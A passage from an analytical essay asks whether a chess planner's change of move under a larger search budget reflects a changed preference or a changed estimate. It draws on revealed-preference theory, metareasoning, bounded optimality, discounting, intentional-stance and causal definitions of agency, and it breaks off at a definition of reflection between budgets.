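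The effect on risk aversion was mixed, since β fell in two models and rose in the other two. A change in β can reverse the ranking of two portfolios. For example, a safe portfolio might have an expected return of 6 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent, and a risky one 12 and 30 percent. With Llama's β of 0.0091, the safe portfolio is worth 4.8 and the risky one 2.5. With a β of 0.0050, they are worth 5.3 and 6.8, which reverses the ranking. The ranking would also reverse for Ministral, but only narrowly. Gemma would prefer the safe portfolio in both conditions, and Qwen3 the risky one.

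These changes in β are weak evidence that reasoning alters attitudes to risk, because rewording the question can change β just as much. Without reasoning, Llama's β was 0.0091 with the original prompt, 0.0058 with a more neutrally worded version, and 0.0002 with a compact table. Ministral's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 with either of the other prompts. With reasoning, Llama's and Ministral's values lie inside the range that rewording produced. Gemma's and Qwen3's lie outside it, but Buchanan and Foster give no standard errors for the estimates with reasoning.

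The comparison also has only two conditions, no reasoning and some reasoning, and it covers position and risk aversion but not transitivity. It therefore can't show whether longer reasoning would add cycles or remove them. Nor can changes in β alone predict what an observer would see, because the order of the options can outweigh the preference. With the fitted values for Llama, the two portfolios above would give:

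| Listed first | Picks the first: no reasoning | Picks the first: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe portfolio | 56% | 91% |
| Risky portfolio | 52% | 95% |

If a tester always listed the same portfolio first, reasoning would seem to strengthen the model's preference for that portfolio, whether it was the safe one or the risky one. The model picks the safe portfolio an average of 52 percent of the time across both orders without reasoning, and 48 percent with it. To detect such a small reversal, a tester would have to show each pair in both orders and repeat each question thousands of times.

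## Is a reversal a change of preference or a change of estimate?

When Leela plays the quiet move X after a short search and the sacrifice Y after a long one, at least three descriptions fit. Leela may have a different preference ordering at each budget. It may have the same goal of winning at every budget but change its estimate of which move leads there. Or it may rank results together with the time they take, so that playing X quickly and Y slowly both follow from one ordering. These descriptions make different predictions about what happens when the agent gets a hint or when search becomes faster, so evidence can partly decide between them.

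### A separate ordering for each budget

Economists have a theory of choices that depend on circumstances as well as on the options. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, write a choice as c(A, f), where A is the set of options and f is a *frame*, meaning anything observable that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Examples of frames are the order of names on a ballot, a deadline that restricts the decision maker to the options it has had time to process, and a limit n on how many options it can consider.

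A decision maker that can consider at most n options looks at the first n in its attention ordering and picks the one that ranks highest in its preference ordering. Suppose the attention ordering is x, y, z, the preference ordering is z, y, x, and n is 2. Offered all three options, the decision maker looks at x and y and picks y. Offered only y and z, it looks at both and picks z. No single ranking produces both choices, although n is the same each time. A planner whose prior leaves some moves almost unsearched could behave in the same way.

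Suppose, though, that the agent does have an ordering at each budget. We can then ask which parts of these orderings no budget reverses. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank x above y if the agent never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances. Here is how this works for three chess moves and two budgets:

| Moves on offer | Choice at 100 simulations | Choice at 10,000 simulations |
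|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X | Y |
| X and Z | X | X |
| Y and Z | Y | Y |
| X, Y and Z | X | Y |

The agent never picks Z when it could have had X or Y, so X and Y both rank above Z. It picks X over Y at one budget and Y over X at the other, so neither move ranks above the other. The result is a *partial ordering*, which is transitive but not complete. Testing more budgets can remove rankings but never add any. For example, if a third budget produced the ranking Y, Z, X, only the ranking of Y above Z would remain.

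Unranked moves differ from tied moves. If two moves are tied, a small bonus to one makes the agent prefer it, but this need not happen if they are unranked. Suppose the agent scores X 0.2 pawns above Y at the small budget and 2 pawns below Y at the large one. If we add 0.1 pawns to X's score, the agent still picks X at the small budget and Y at the large one.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that this ranking contains no cycles as long as the agent makes a choice from every finite set of options. They also show that any ranking that draws more distinctions sometimes places an option the agent chose below another that was available. When the agent's choice switches between circumstances, they call it a "choice reversal", which they consider more precise than the usual "preference reversal".

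But the ranking doesn't order the pair we wanted to know about. It is also empty if random seeds count as circumstances and the program samples its moves, because every move has some chance of being played. Salant and Rubinstein describe a buyer with the same problem, who multiplies each product's value by the number of advertisements for it. Enough advertising can make the buyer choose any product, so the ranking is empty even though the buyer has a definite value for each product.

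An observer could get a fuller ranking by ignoring some of the choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow this for choices that are a poor guide to a person's welfare, but they point out that we can't work out which ones to ignore from choices alone. If someone picks x over y at the moment of consumption and y over x beforehand, one observer may trust the earlier choice because it was free of temptation, and another may trust the later one because the person could then appreciate the reward properly. Ignoring Leela's short searches needs a similar argument. The puzzles provide a good one, since the sacrifice wins and the short search missed it. But using this argument means assuming that Leela was trying to win at both budgets, which already treats the reversal as a change of estimate.

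The surviving ranking also mixes preference with attention. In the example with a limit on options, x ranks above y exactly when x comes before y in both the attention ordering and the preference ordering, and the two orderings play identical roles. An observer who knows n can separate them, because a choice between two options shows which one the decision maker looks at first if it considers only one, and which one it prefers if it considers both. By analogy, Leela's choice after very little search mostly reveals its prior, which is a poor candidate for a preference.

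### Watching a choice develop

Someone who picks X after an incomplete search may prefer X to Y, or may not have noticed Y. Final choices alone do not contain enough information about the search to tell these cases apart, and Caplin and Dean (2008) argued that a simple model can rationalise any standard choice data. In *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, Caplin and Dean (2011) propose also recording the person's provisional choice at each point during deliberation, and they work out when such a record is consistent with sequential search.

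An anytime planner produces this record automatically. In the simplest kind of sequential search, the searcher looks at options one at a time, learns each one's exact value, and keeps the best so far. A switch from X to Y means that Y is better, and the searcher never returns to an option it has dropped, except in a tie.

Chess programs don't fit this simple model. In Heinz's experiments, DarkThought often returned to a move it had chosen earlier and then dropped. Ties could explain some of these returns, but near-ties could not, because the simple model assumes exact scores. The program must be revising its scores for moves it has already examined, so its latest switch isn't reliable evidence of which move is better. People seem to come closer to the simple model, at least in the laboratory. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) found that most of their subjects searched sequentially and stopped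 when they found a good enough option.

### One goal and changing estimates

An agent with a fixed ranking of final outcomes can still reverse its choice of moves when its estimates change, and the later estimates need not be better.

The method that Jacob and colleagues developed, the *latent inference budget model*, uses this idea to infer an agent's goal and its budget together. It assumes that the observer knows the planner but not the rewards or how long the agent searched. It then looks for the values of θ, which describes the rewards, and η, which describes how often the agent uses each budget, that maximise

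Σ log Σ_β p(β | η) · π(a | s; R_θ, β)

Here π(a | s; R_θ, β) is the probability that a planner with rewards R_θ and budget β picks action a in situation s. The observer never sees the budget, so the inner sum weights this probability by p(β | η), the probability that the agent used budget β. The outer sum adds the results for all observed actions. Trying many budgets takes little compute if the planner is an anytime algorithm.

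The usual alternative is the Boltzmann model, in which an agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β · R(s,a)), where β measures how accurately the agent chooses. A mistake is less likely the more reward it loses, regardless of how hard it is to find a better action. The model therefore can't account for the agent in the maze with two stars, which gives up on the orange star only because the route to it is harder to find.

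Suppose an agent reaches the orange star in 9 of 10 easy mazes and 2 of 10 hard ones, and the routes are equally long. A Boltzmann model has to assign the same probability of success to all 20 mazes, and the best fit is 55 percent. A model with limited search can assign 90 percent to the easy mazes and 20 percent to the hard ones, which makes the observations about 250 times as likely.

However, a model in which the agent prefers orange in easy mazes and blue in hard ones fits these observations equally well, though an observer might reject it as contrived. A better test is to give the agent a hint. Jacob and colleagues suggest that someone who knew the agent's budget could help it by telling it to move right at the start of the maze. If the hint brings the orange star within reach of its search, an agent that wanted orange all along should now go there, while one that prefers blue in hard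 mazes should ignore the hint.

The maze experiment supports the method's ability to recover budgets more than its ability to recover goals. The method predicted 44 percent of actions, while models with a fixed look-ahead predicted 5 percent with zero steps and 16 percent with 20. Since the method recovered the budgets almost perfectly, Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors came entirely from the rewards it inferred, which would mean it got the agents' goals partly wrong. But the simulated agents chose their actions at random, with better actions more likely, so even an observer who knew the true rewards would have mispredicted some of them. We therefore can't tell from the 44 percent how well the method recovered the goals.

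A second experiment used human chess games. A network that imitated human moves without searching predicted 42.1 percent of moves. Adding MCTS with a fitted exploration constant for each group of players raised this to 43.8 percent, and fitting the search budget instead gave 44.2 percent. The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players and for slower games, which suggests they measure something real. But Jacob and colleagues trained the evaluator before fitting the budgets, so this experiment did not infer goals and limits together.

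In general, an observer can't separate an agent's goal from its planner by behaviour alone. An agent that always picks the best option by some standard makes the same choices as one that always picks the worst option by the opposite standard. The observer has to assume something about how the agent chooses before inferring what it wants.

With a search-based agent, we can read the program to check whether its preferences change with the budget. AlphaZero's values for a win, a draw and a loss are the same at every budget, so a switch from X to Y doesn't reflect a change in them. A larger budget also should not change the choice when even the smallest is enough to see the result of every move, as when one move gives checkmate and the others lose at once.

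### When neither the goal nor the scores change

This description fits one earlier example less well. The program whose prior favoured move A switched to B after about 1,600 simulations. Its values for the final outcomes and its average scores for the two moves stayed the same, and only the influence of the prior changed.

We could call the reversal a change of estimate if we say that the program's real estimate combines the prior with the scores, and gives the scores more weight as they accumulate. This makes sense if the prior contains evidence about which move is better. AlphaZero's prior does, because it was trained to match the results of earlier searches.

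We could also count the shrinking penalty for departing from the prior as part of the program's objective, which would then change with the budget. The calculation is the same, but this description makes a reversal sound like a change of preference. It would be odd to say the program values agreement with its prior for its own sake, since nobody rewards it for agreeing and the penalty disappears with more search.

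During training, programmers add random noise to the prior to make the program explore. The noise contains no evidence about the moves, so a reversal it causes is an error that the programmers tolerate, rather than a better-informed estimate or a new goal.

### Time as part of the outcome

So far, searching has had no cost. For a robot or a vehicle, time spent planning delays everything else. Burns, Ruml and Do (2013), in *Heuristic Search When Time Matters*, therefore give the planner a utility that covers both the plan and the search:

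U = −(w_f · g + w_t · t)

Here g is the cost of carrying out the plan and t is the time spent finding it. The ratio w_f / w_t is how many units of time the user would spend to reduce the plan's cost by one unit. If g is the travel time and the two weights are equal, the planner tries to minimise the total time until it reaches its goal.

Burns and colleagues demonstrated this with three characters crossing a video-game map. The first stood still while it worked out the shortest path. The second set off almost immediately but took such a winding route that it arrived about 30 seconds after the first. The third weighed search time against travel time and reached the goal before the first had started moving.

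An agent that prefers to arrive sooner can switch plans when its computer gets faster, without any change in that preference. Suppose it already has a route that takes 60 seconds, and 20 seconds of search would find one that takes 45. Searching brings the total to 65 seconds, so it should take the route it has. On a computer twice as fast, the search takes 10 seconds and the total is 55, so it should search and take the 45-second route.

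In practice, the agent doesn't know in advance what a search will find. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald dealt with this in their 1991 work on *metareasoning*, which means reasoning about how much to reason. They treat a computation as an action with a value of its own:

value of a computation = expected value of the best option afterwards − value of the best option now − cost

Suppose that move A is worth 0.50 and move B is worth either 0.65 or 0.25, with equal probability. B's expected value is 0.45, so an agent that moves now plays A. A further search would reveal B's true value. The agent would then play B if it is worth 0.65 and A otherwise, for an average of (0.65 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.575. The search is therefore worth 0.075 before any penalty for computing. If the penalty is 0.05, the agent should search, and half the time it will play B. If the penalty is 0.10, the agent should play A immediately.

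This explains why an agent that controls its own budget might stop at different points and so make different choices, but not why Leela changes its move when a tester sets the budget. By the time Leela chooses, the search time has passed whichever move it picks. Burns and colleagues note that when the cost of time is linear, the passage of time lowers the utility of every outcome equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. Only a change in estimates can then reverse the choice.

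A deadline can make an agent choose differently after planning for longer, even if its preferences and estimates stay the same. Suppose a delivery robot has 60 seconds to arrive. Route X takes 45 seconds and uses little power, while route Y takes 20 seconds and uses more. After 10 seconds of planning, either route would get the robot there in time, so it takes X. After 30 seconds, only Y would, so it takes Y. This isn't a reversal by the definition used here, because the options have changed and taking X now means arriving late.

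### Planners that choose when to stop

Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024), in *Stop! Planner Time*, built an agent that makes this trade-off itself. Its trained controller watched a planner and decided, at up to 20 points, whether to let it continue or to act on its current plan. Each further step of planning carried a penalty in the same units used to score the plan. In one set of problems, the agent looked for treasure on a simulated seabed, where deeper treasure tended to be more valuable. On 1,000 new problems, the controller usually stopped earlier when the penalty was larger. It also switched the planner to settings that find a rough plan quickly. An observer who saw only the resulting routes might mistake the effect of a larger penalty for a change in how much the agent values treasure.

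In *Dynamic Thinker*, Wang gave the planner itself a similar choice. The task was to pack a knapsack with the most valuable selection from nine items, with a penalty for each search step. As the penalty rose from 0.0001 to 0.002, the average search fell from 7.9 steps per decision to 3.0. Wang trained a separate agent for each penalty, so the results compare agents with different goals, not one agent under different budgets.

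Stopping times are an unreliable guide to how much an agent values time, because the agent may be bad at deciding when to stop. In a version of Wang's task with a bonus for a perfect selection, the agent with the largest search penalty averaged 1.21 after the penalty was subtracted. An agent that always searched for nine steps scored 1.60, so the trained agent searched too little even by its own objective.

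Simple stopping rules can lead to the same mistake. Calculating the full value of thinking is usually harder than solving the original problem, so many programs consider only one further step at a time. Suppose finding B's value in the example takes two steps, each of which subtracts 0.02 from the payoff, and the first step alone reveals nothing. Together, the steps are worth 0.075 − 0.04 = 0.035. But a program that considers only the next step calculates a loss of 0.02 with no benefit, so it plays A. Budd and colleagues found that their planner almost always needed more than one step to produce its first plan, so such a rule would have stopped it after a single step.

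It may therefore be better to judge the whole program than each decision. As Wang points out, a program that searched the entire game tree would play chess perfectly, but it would take longer than the age of the universe to choose most of its moves. In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined a standard that takes this into account, called *bounded optimality*. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would achieve a higher expected utility:

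l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

The value V of a program l is the expected utility of running it on machine M in environment E. The best program for a slow computer may play X where the best program for a fast one plays Y, even though both have the same goal. A bounded-optimal program may also make avoidable mistakes in some positions, because avoiding them would take time that is more useful elsewhere.

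Bounded optimality measures how well a program serves a given utility function. We can't use it to find out which utility function an agent has, because every program is bounded optimal for a utility function that rewards exactly what the program does. But if we know the goal from the program's design, as with AlphaZero, bounded optimality shows that reversals between budgets are not evidence against a single goal.

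### A goal that is inconsistent over time

Some agents reverse their preferences even with perfect estimates. This can happen when an agent discounts later rewards *hyperbolically*, for example by dividing a reward d days away by 1 + d. Suppose it can have 10 units on one day or 15 units the day after. Ten days before the first reward, these are worth 10/11 = 0.91 and 15/12 = 1.25, so the agent plans to wait for the larger one. When the day of the smaller reward arrives, they are worth 10 and 7.5, so it takes the smaller one. The agent knew both rewards and their dates from the start, so a longer search would not have changed either choice.

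*Geometric* discounting, which multiplies a reward by a constant factor γ for each day of delay, avoids this reversal. As two rewards get closer, their values grow by the same proportion, so their order stays the same.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) compared different kinds of discounting in an MCTS agent that knew exactly how its environment worked. At each step, the agent could take a reward of 4 immediately or move along a path that paid 1,000 after six steps. Over 200 steps, always following the path earned 33,000, and always taking the small reward earned 792.

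In one hyperbolic discounting setting, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward now and start along the path next time, so it never started and earned 792. Lamont and colleagues compared each action with the plan the agent had made one step earlier and counted 200 contradictions. They found none with geometric discounting. The geometric agent still switched erratically between the two courses of action at γ = 0.5, which they attribute to errors in the tree search. A larger budget should reduce this switching.

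The hyperbolic result is better as an illustration of the theory than as a test of it. With the paper's discount formula and setting, starting along the path immediately is worth about 100, while taking the small reward first is worth about 89. An exact planner would therefore start immediately, so the agent's procrastination may come partly from the search or from how the program implemented the discounting.

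An agent's behaviour can also change over time without being inconsistent. In another run, a reward received t steps after the start had a weight proportional to t^(−1.01). The agent took the small reward for about 100 steps and then gradually switched to the path. This did not contradict its previous plan, because the relative weight of any two dates stayed fixed. The agent became more patient because a six-step delay increases t by a smaller proportion late in the run than at the beginning.

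Discounting can't explain AlphaZero's reversals in chess, because its score for a win doesn't depend on when the game ends.

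## Do the planner and its evaluator count as one agent?

Describing a reversal as one agent's change of estimate assumes there is only one agent. But AlphaZero's evaluator learns to predict results, its prior learns to imitate searches, and its planner looks for moves with high scores, so one could also count them as several agents with different aims. *Position* (2025), a paper on language model agents, argues that attributing planning or reasoning to an agent requires criteria that separate it from its environment and a way to recognise it again later. For a chess program like AlphaZero, this means deciding whether the evaluator is part of the agent or something the agent uses, and whether it remains the same agent when the evaluator, planner or budget changes.

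### Predicting the program's moves

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes a player trying to predict a chess computer's next move. The player could trace the electrical signals (the physical stance) or follow the program's instructions (the design stance), but with a good program both take far too long. It is easier to assume that the computer wants to win, ask what it knows about the position, and look for the best move. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*, and anything whose behaviour we can predict this way is an intentional system. The label depends on who is making the prediction, so a repairman can treat the same computer as a set of circuits without contradicting the player.

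By this standard, the planner and evaluator together are an intentional system. The evaluator also qualifies on its own. It makes no moves, but we can predict its output by treating it as if it wanted to judge correctly who is winning. The definition allows one intentional system to contain another.

In a later example from Dennett, a chess programmer said of a rival program that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board, even though nothing in the program stated such a rule. In a program like AlphaZero, the habit could come from a prior that favours queen moves, an evaluator that overrates an active queen, and a search too short to reach the moves that chase it. A longer search might end the habit without any change in the network. The combination of network and search therefore has the wish to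 win at every compute budget, but the belief about the queen only at a particular one.

Dennett also notes that when such a prediction fails, we usually revise what we think the system knows before we doubt its rationality. Someone who says Leela missed the sacrifice because it hadn't searched far enough is doing the same.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation. An observer compares two kinds of description. A *device* maps inputs directly to outputs, and an *agent* acts to achieve some goal. If both are equally likely at the start, then

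P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tested this on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device description gives an action for each combination of the last move and what is in front of the triangle. The agent description has the triangle heading for one balloon by the shortest route, with some rate of random mistakes. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability of each path, so lower numbers mean a better explanation:

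| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 92.1 with one goal, 30.3 if the goal can change |

The third path is a poor route, but it is still almost 100,000 times as likely under the agent description as under the device description. A planner can therefore make many mistakes and still count as an agent.

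Treating a reversal as a change of goal, as the last path suggests, divides the probability of the description by (t + 1) times the number of possible goals, where t is the step at which the goal changes. With two possible goals, a change at move 40 divides the probability by 82. If a tester kept alternating between two budgets, an observer who explained each new choice by a new goal would incur this reduction every time, while an observer who knew the budgets and kept the goal fixed would not. However, the agents in this model plan perfectly apart from random slips, so the second observer would also need a model of limited search, such as the one Jacob and colleagues developed.

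The calculation does not show where the agent's boundary lies, because Orseau and colleagues assume that the observer has already picked out a system. One of their examples is the policy network from AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor. This network plays Go well even without search. Describing it as a device takes a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas the goal of winning at Go is easy to state. So the network, which serves as the search's prior, can count as an agent by itself, with the same goal as the whole program.

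Predicting behaviour from a goal also tends to confuse wanting something with being able to get it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two by inferring a language model's abilities from subtasks, then measuring how far the model uses them in a larger task. Most of the models tested were not fully goal-directed by this measure.

Leela's puzzles allow a similar comparison. The evaluator usually scores the position after the sacrifice higher than the one after the prior's quiet move, but the network doesn't use these scores when it plays without search. Using them requires running the evaluator on the position after each move and comparing the results, as a planner does. By this measure, the planner and network together are more goal-directed than the network alone.

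### Acting differently when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. Its position may be optimal for stopping the water, even though it isn't trying to stop anything, and the paper uses this example against definitions that consider only what a system actually does, including that of Orseau and colleagues.

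Their simplest agent is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, and ice makes it slip the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and the mouse learns of this, it should switch to the left. The mouse also responds to changes in the ice, but only as long as the mouse's position affects whether it gets the cheese. From this, the experimenter can infer that the mouse values the cheese for its own sake and its position only as a means.

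To run the same test on the chess program, suppose that stalemate, normally a draw, now counts as a win for the player who causes it. The frozen evaluator gives every position the same score as before, so it fails the test. If the programmers train it again under the new rule, its scores change. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process as an agent, but usually not the policy it produces, because the policy no longer adapts. For the same reason, they count a thermostat as an agent only together with its designers, who would have built it differently for a different heater.

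The planner complicates this, because it gets the rules from a simulator that programmers can edit without touching the network. Suppose they change the score for stalemate. If stalemate is two moves away, the search reaches it, receives the new score and may choose a different move. If it is thirty moves away, the search probably stops earlier, and the evaluator still scores the position as if stalemate were a draw. The planner and frozen evaluator together therefore pass the test only in some positions, and in more of them with a larger budget. With no search, the program fails everywhere unless we include its training. MuZero searches in a learned model, so editing the real rules would not change its choices until it had learned from new games.

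Kenton and colleagues also consider a system similar to the planner and evaluator. A *critic* predicts the reward for each action, and an *actor* uses these predictions to choose one. The actor's goal is to choose the action with the highest predicted reward. The critic's goal is to predict accurately, and its penalty is (R − Y)² when it predicts Y and the reward is R.

Suppose the critic correctly estimates a reward of 0.6 for the first action and 0.4 for the second, so the actor takes the first. The experimenter then changes the world so that the second action's reward is 0.9. If the critic's estimates stay fixed, the actor still takes the first action, because it responds only to the critic. If the critic learns the new reward, the actor switches. The actor and critic respond to different things and have different goals, so the method finds two agents. If the experimenter leaves the critic's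 estimates out of the model and records only actions, states and rewards, the method finds one agent that seeks reward.

Both descriptions are accurate, but mixing them can mislead. If we treated only the critic as an agent, we would conclude that the system tries to predict rewards but not to influence them. We would then say that the chess program forecasts the results of its games without trying to win.

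The choice of variables also affects what the program seems to value. If a model leaves out what an agent ultimately cares about, the method labels the nearest causes of the missing variable as the agent's goal. If the model includes the evaluator's score but not the result of the game, the method would therefore label a high score as the goal. If the model also includes the result and the training process, the score becomes a means of winning. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the same definition of agency for systems of people, AI agents and their environment, where someone also has to choose which variables to include.

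### Parts with rankings of their own

Some systems have no single ranking because their parts have different preferences. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* describes a committee that chooses a pizza and changes its choice only if every member agrees. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. The committee won't exchange a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, but it will exchange either for a pizza with both.

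The committee's preferences are incomplete, since it ranks neither single topping above the other. Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind, in which each member ranks all the options, can represent any preferences without cycles. If there are finitely many options, the committee has finitely many members.

In the chess program, the prior ranks moves and the evaluator ranks positions, and the two can disagree. In the earlier example, the prior strongly favoured move A, while B scored slightly higher. The search rule adds the prior's bonus to the average score, so the program switches from A to B as the search grows. Neither the prior nor the evaluator has a veto, except that a prior of exactly zero acts as one. A committee that required unanimity would keep its current move when its members disagreed, but a chess program has no current move to keep.

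The prior's influence shrinks as the search continues, which also suggests that the prior is a source of information and not a member with interests. A first guess should lose influence as evidence accumulates, while a member with a permanent vote would keep it. The prior would have a permanent vote if the program always chose the move with the highest average of prior and score. If move A had a prior of 0.9 and a score of 0.50, and move B had a prior of 0.1 and a score of 0.55, A would average 0.70 and B 0.325, and the program would play A however long it searched. The evaluator's scores do keep their influence until the search reaches the end of the game, but the evaluator has no stake in which move the program plays, because its training rewards accurate scores for both good and bad positions.

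A committee fits the program better if its members are the same program at different budgets. In the earlier example with moves X, Y and Z, a committee of the program at 100 simulations and the program at 10,000 would exchange Z for X or Y but never exchange X and Y for each other, which matches Bernheim and Rangel's partial ordering. But the program doesn't behave like this committee at either budget. To get that behavior, a programmer would have to run both searches and let either one block an exchange.

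Committees can also describe preferences that depend on history. Wentworth's example is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, DC, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. The preferences become consistent if we split New York into two states, one for each route. A program that reuses its search tree likewise needs a separate state for each combination of position and stored tree. *Why Not Subagents?* traces the argument to the question of what utility function financial markets have. In general they have none, because the distribution of wealth among traders is a hidden state. That hidden state belongs to traders who each have preferences, whereas a search tree contains only scores and visit counts. Limited information or computation can also leave preferences incomplete, so incompleteness alone doesn't show that a system has subagents.

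### How training ties the parts together

AlphaZero's parts fit together because they learn from the same games. In each self-play search, the planner divides its simulations among the possible moves, and training then moves the prior towards those shares. The next search starts from the improved prior and produces a new training target. If one long search would change which move the program prefers, training on repeated short searches can produce the same change.

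The example with A and B shows how. Suppose that the scores stay at 0.50 and 0.55, that each search has 800 simulations, and that the network learns the visit shares exactly after each round. The formula of Grill and colleagues then gives:

| Rounds of training | Prior for A | Share of A after 800 simulations | Budgets at which the program plays A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 64% | Up to about 1,600 |
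| 1 | 64% | 37% | Up to about 190 |
| 2 | 37% | 19% | None |
| 3 | 19% | 10% | None |

After two rounds, the program chooses B with or without search, so the reversal is gone. Real training is slower and noisier, and the scores change too, but it also moves the choice made without search towards the one made with search.

The evaluator also depends on the planner. It learns to predict the results of games in which the program plays both sides at the training budget. Suppose the program wins a type of endgame 60 percent of the time with 800 simulations per move and draws the rest. The evaluator learns to score that endgame at 0.6. If the program always wins it with 100,000 simulations per move, the correct score at that budget is 1. The evaluator's score therefore measures how well the program does from a position at the training budget, though we usually read it as a fact about the position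 itself.

This connection weakens at much larger budgets, such as those AlphaZero had in its matches. If only a match-length search finds a winning sacrifice, the short searches used in training do little to raise that move's probability in the prior. Training does extend what 800 simulations can find, since each search starts with a prior that already reflects earlier searches. But the network has to produce its output in a single pass, and Leela's puzzles show that a gap remains in a strong, fully trained program. Training can also copy errors. If 800-simulation searches consistently favour a losing move, training raises its probability in the prior, at least until game results lower the evaluator's scores.

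The prior and evaluator may also disagree with each other, and with the search, much more in unfamiliar positions than in normal play. Self-play corrects the network only in positions that occur in its games, so in a composed chess problem with five knights on one side, the prior and evaluator have to generalize from ordinary positions.

### Replacing one part at a time

Common training is a reason to treat the parts as one system, but one program can still contain two agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. In self-play, the same network and planner choose the moves for White and Black. The two sides have the same beliefs about every position but want opposite results, so they count as two bundles. Kenton and colleagues' test also finds two agents if the model has a separate payoff for each side.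 If the model has only one variable for the result, the test wrongly merges the two players. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this problem for any agents that share a goal variable.

Now take the program playing one side of a match, and replace its evaluator, its planner or its budget while leaving the other two alone. The criteria give different answers about whether the agent is still the same:

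| Change | Prediction | Causation | Committee of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evaluator, also trained to predict results | Same agent with new beliefs | Same agent in the coarse model, new critic in the fine one | Different agent, with a new member |
| New planner that also looks ahead | Same agent with different mistakes | Same agent in the coarse model, new actor in the fine one | Different agent, with a new voting rule |
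| New budget | Same agent with different estimates | Same agent, unless one budget allows no search | Different agent, with new voting weights |

The first change happened between the two versions of Stockfish that Fluri and colleagues compared. An opponent could predict either version by assuming it wanted to win, even where the two scored a position differently. The answer changes if the new evaluator has a different target. An evaluator that only counts captured pieces would make the program pursue captures even when they ruined its position, except where the search reached the end of the game. Judged by either prediction or causation, the program would then have a different goal, and so be a different agent.

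For an account based on beliefs and desires, the speed of the replacement may also matter. *How to Count AIs* suggests that an agent can persist after all its original elements have gone, like the ship of Theseus, whose planks were replaced one by one. AlphaZero's training changes its network gradually. Installing an unrelated evaluator keeps the desire to win but replaces many beliefs at once, and the paper leaves open when one agent ends and a new one begins.

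If we replace MCTS with iterative deepening and keep the evaluator, the program still tries to win and still responds to edited rules within reach of its search. But it makes different mistakes, and its evaluator still predicts the results of play by the old MCTS program. If we instead replace MCTS with a rule that always plays the move the prior rates highest, the program stops responding to edited rules. Under the causal test it then counts as an agent only together with its training, although an opponent may still predict it well by assuming that it wants to win.

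Under the committee view, changing only the budget produces a different agent, because the prior has less influence as the search grows. That view requires the prior and evaluator to have interests of their own, but neither their training nor the planner's use of them supports this. Under the causal test, the important difference is between no search and some search, since even a short search can respond to a new rule when the end of the game is near. Going from 800 simulations to 100,000 lets the program respond in more positions but doesn't change its goal.

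## Can an agent coherently expect more thought to change its ranking?

An agent with a fixed goal can change its ranking of moves when it searches longer, because its estimates of their values change. If it prefers X now but expects to prefer Y after another minute of search, it seems to have a reason to choose Y now, and continuing to prefer X looks inconsistent. Whether it is inconsistent depends on how the agent's present estimates relate to the ones it expects to have later. Standard probability theory describes this relation well when the new estimates come from observation, but not when they come from thinking.

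### Thinking without observing

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer running a program we know, whose output we can't predict. The input might depend on a coin toss we didn't see, or the program might compute something we haven't had time to work out, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Thought alone can settle the digit but not the coin toss.

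Probability theory allows uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. Under its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is even, then its being even is a mathematical truth, which follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore also be certain that the digit is even. Similarly, in chess, the rules and the position determine whether the sacrifice Y wins by force, so anyone who is certain of the rules must give a forced win a probability of 1 or 0, and no search could change it. Philosophers call this requirement *logical omniscience*.

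*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, first published 1967) considers a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of π. The theory of personal probability would require this person to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking proposed requiring people to respect a logical relation only once they know about it. A program that hasn't found the winning line may then give Y a probability of 0.5. But as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, this weaker requirement leaves open which probabilities to assign before we have a proof, so the program could just as well give Y a probability of 0.01.

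The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950, and he later used the term *dynamic probabilities* for probabilities that change through thought alone. His 1977 paper on them used computer chess as its main case. Chess suits the purpose because both players see the whole board, so any change in a program's estimate during a search must come from computation rather than from new observations.

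### Reflection between budgets

Let V_b(a) be the agent's estimate of move a at budget b, and let K_b be everything it knows at that budget, including the results of its search so far. For any larger budget B, *reflection* requires that

V_b(a) = E[V_B(a) | K_b]

The right-hand side is the average of the estimates the agent might have at budget B, weighted by the probabilities it gives them at budget b.

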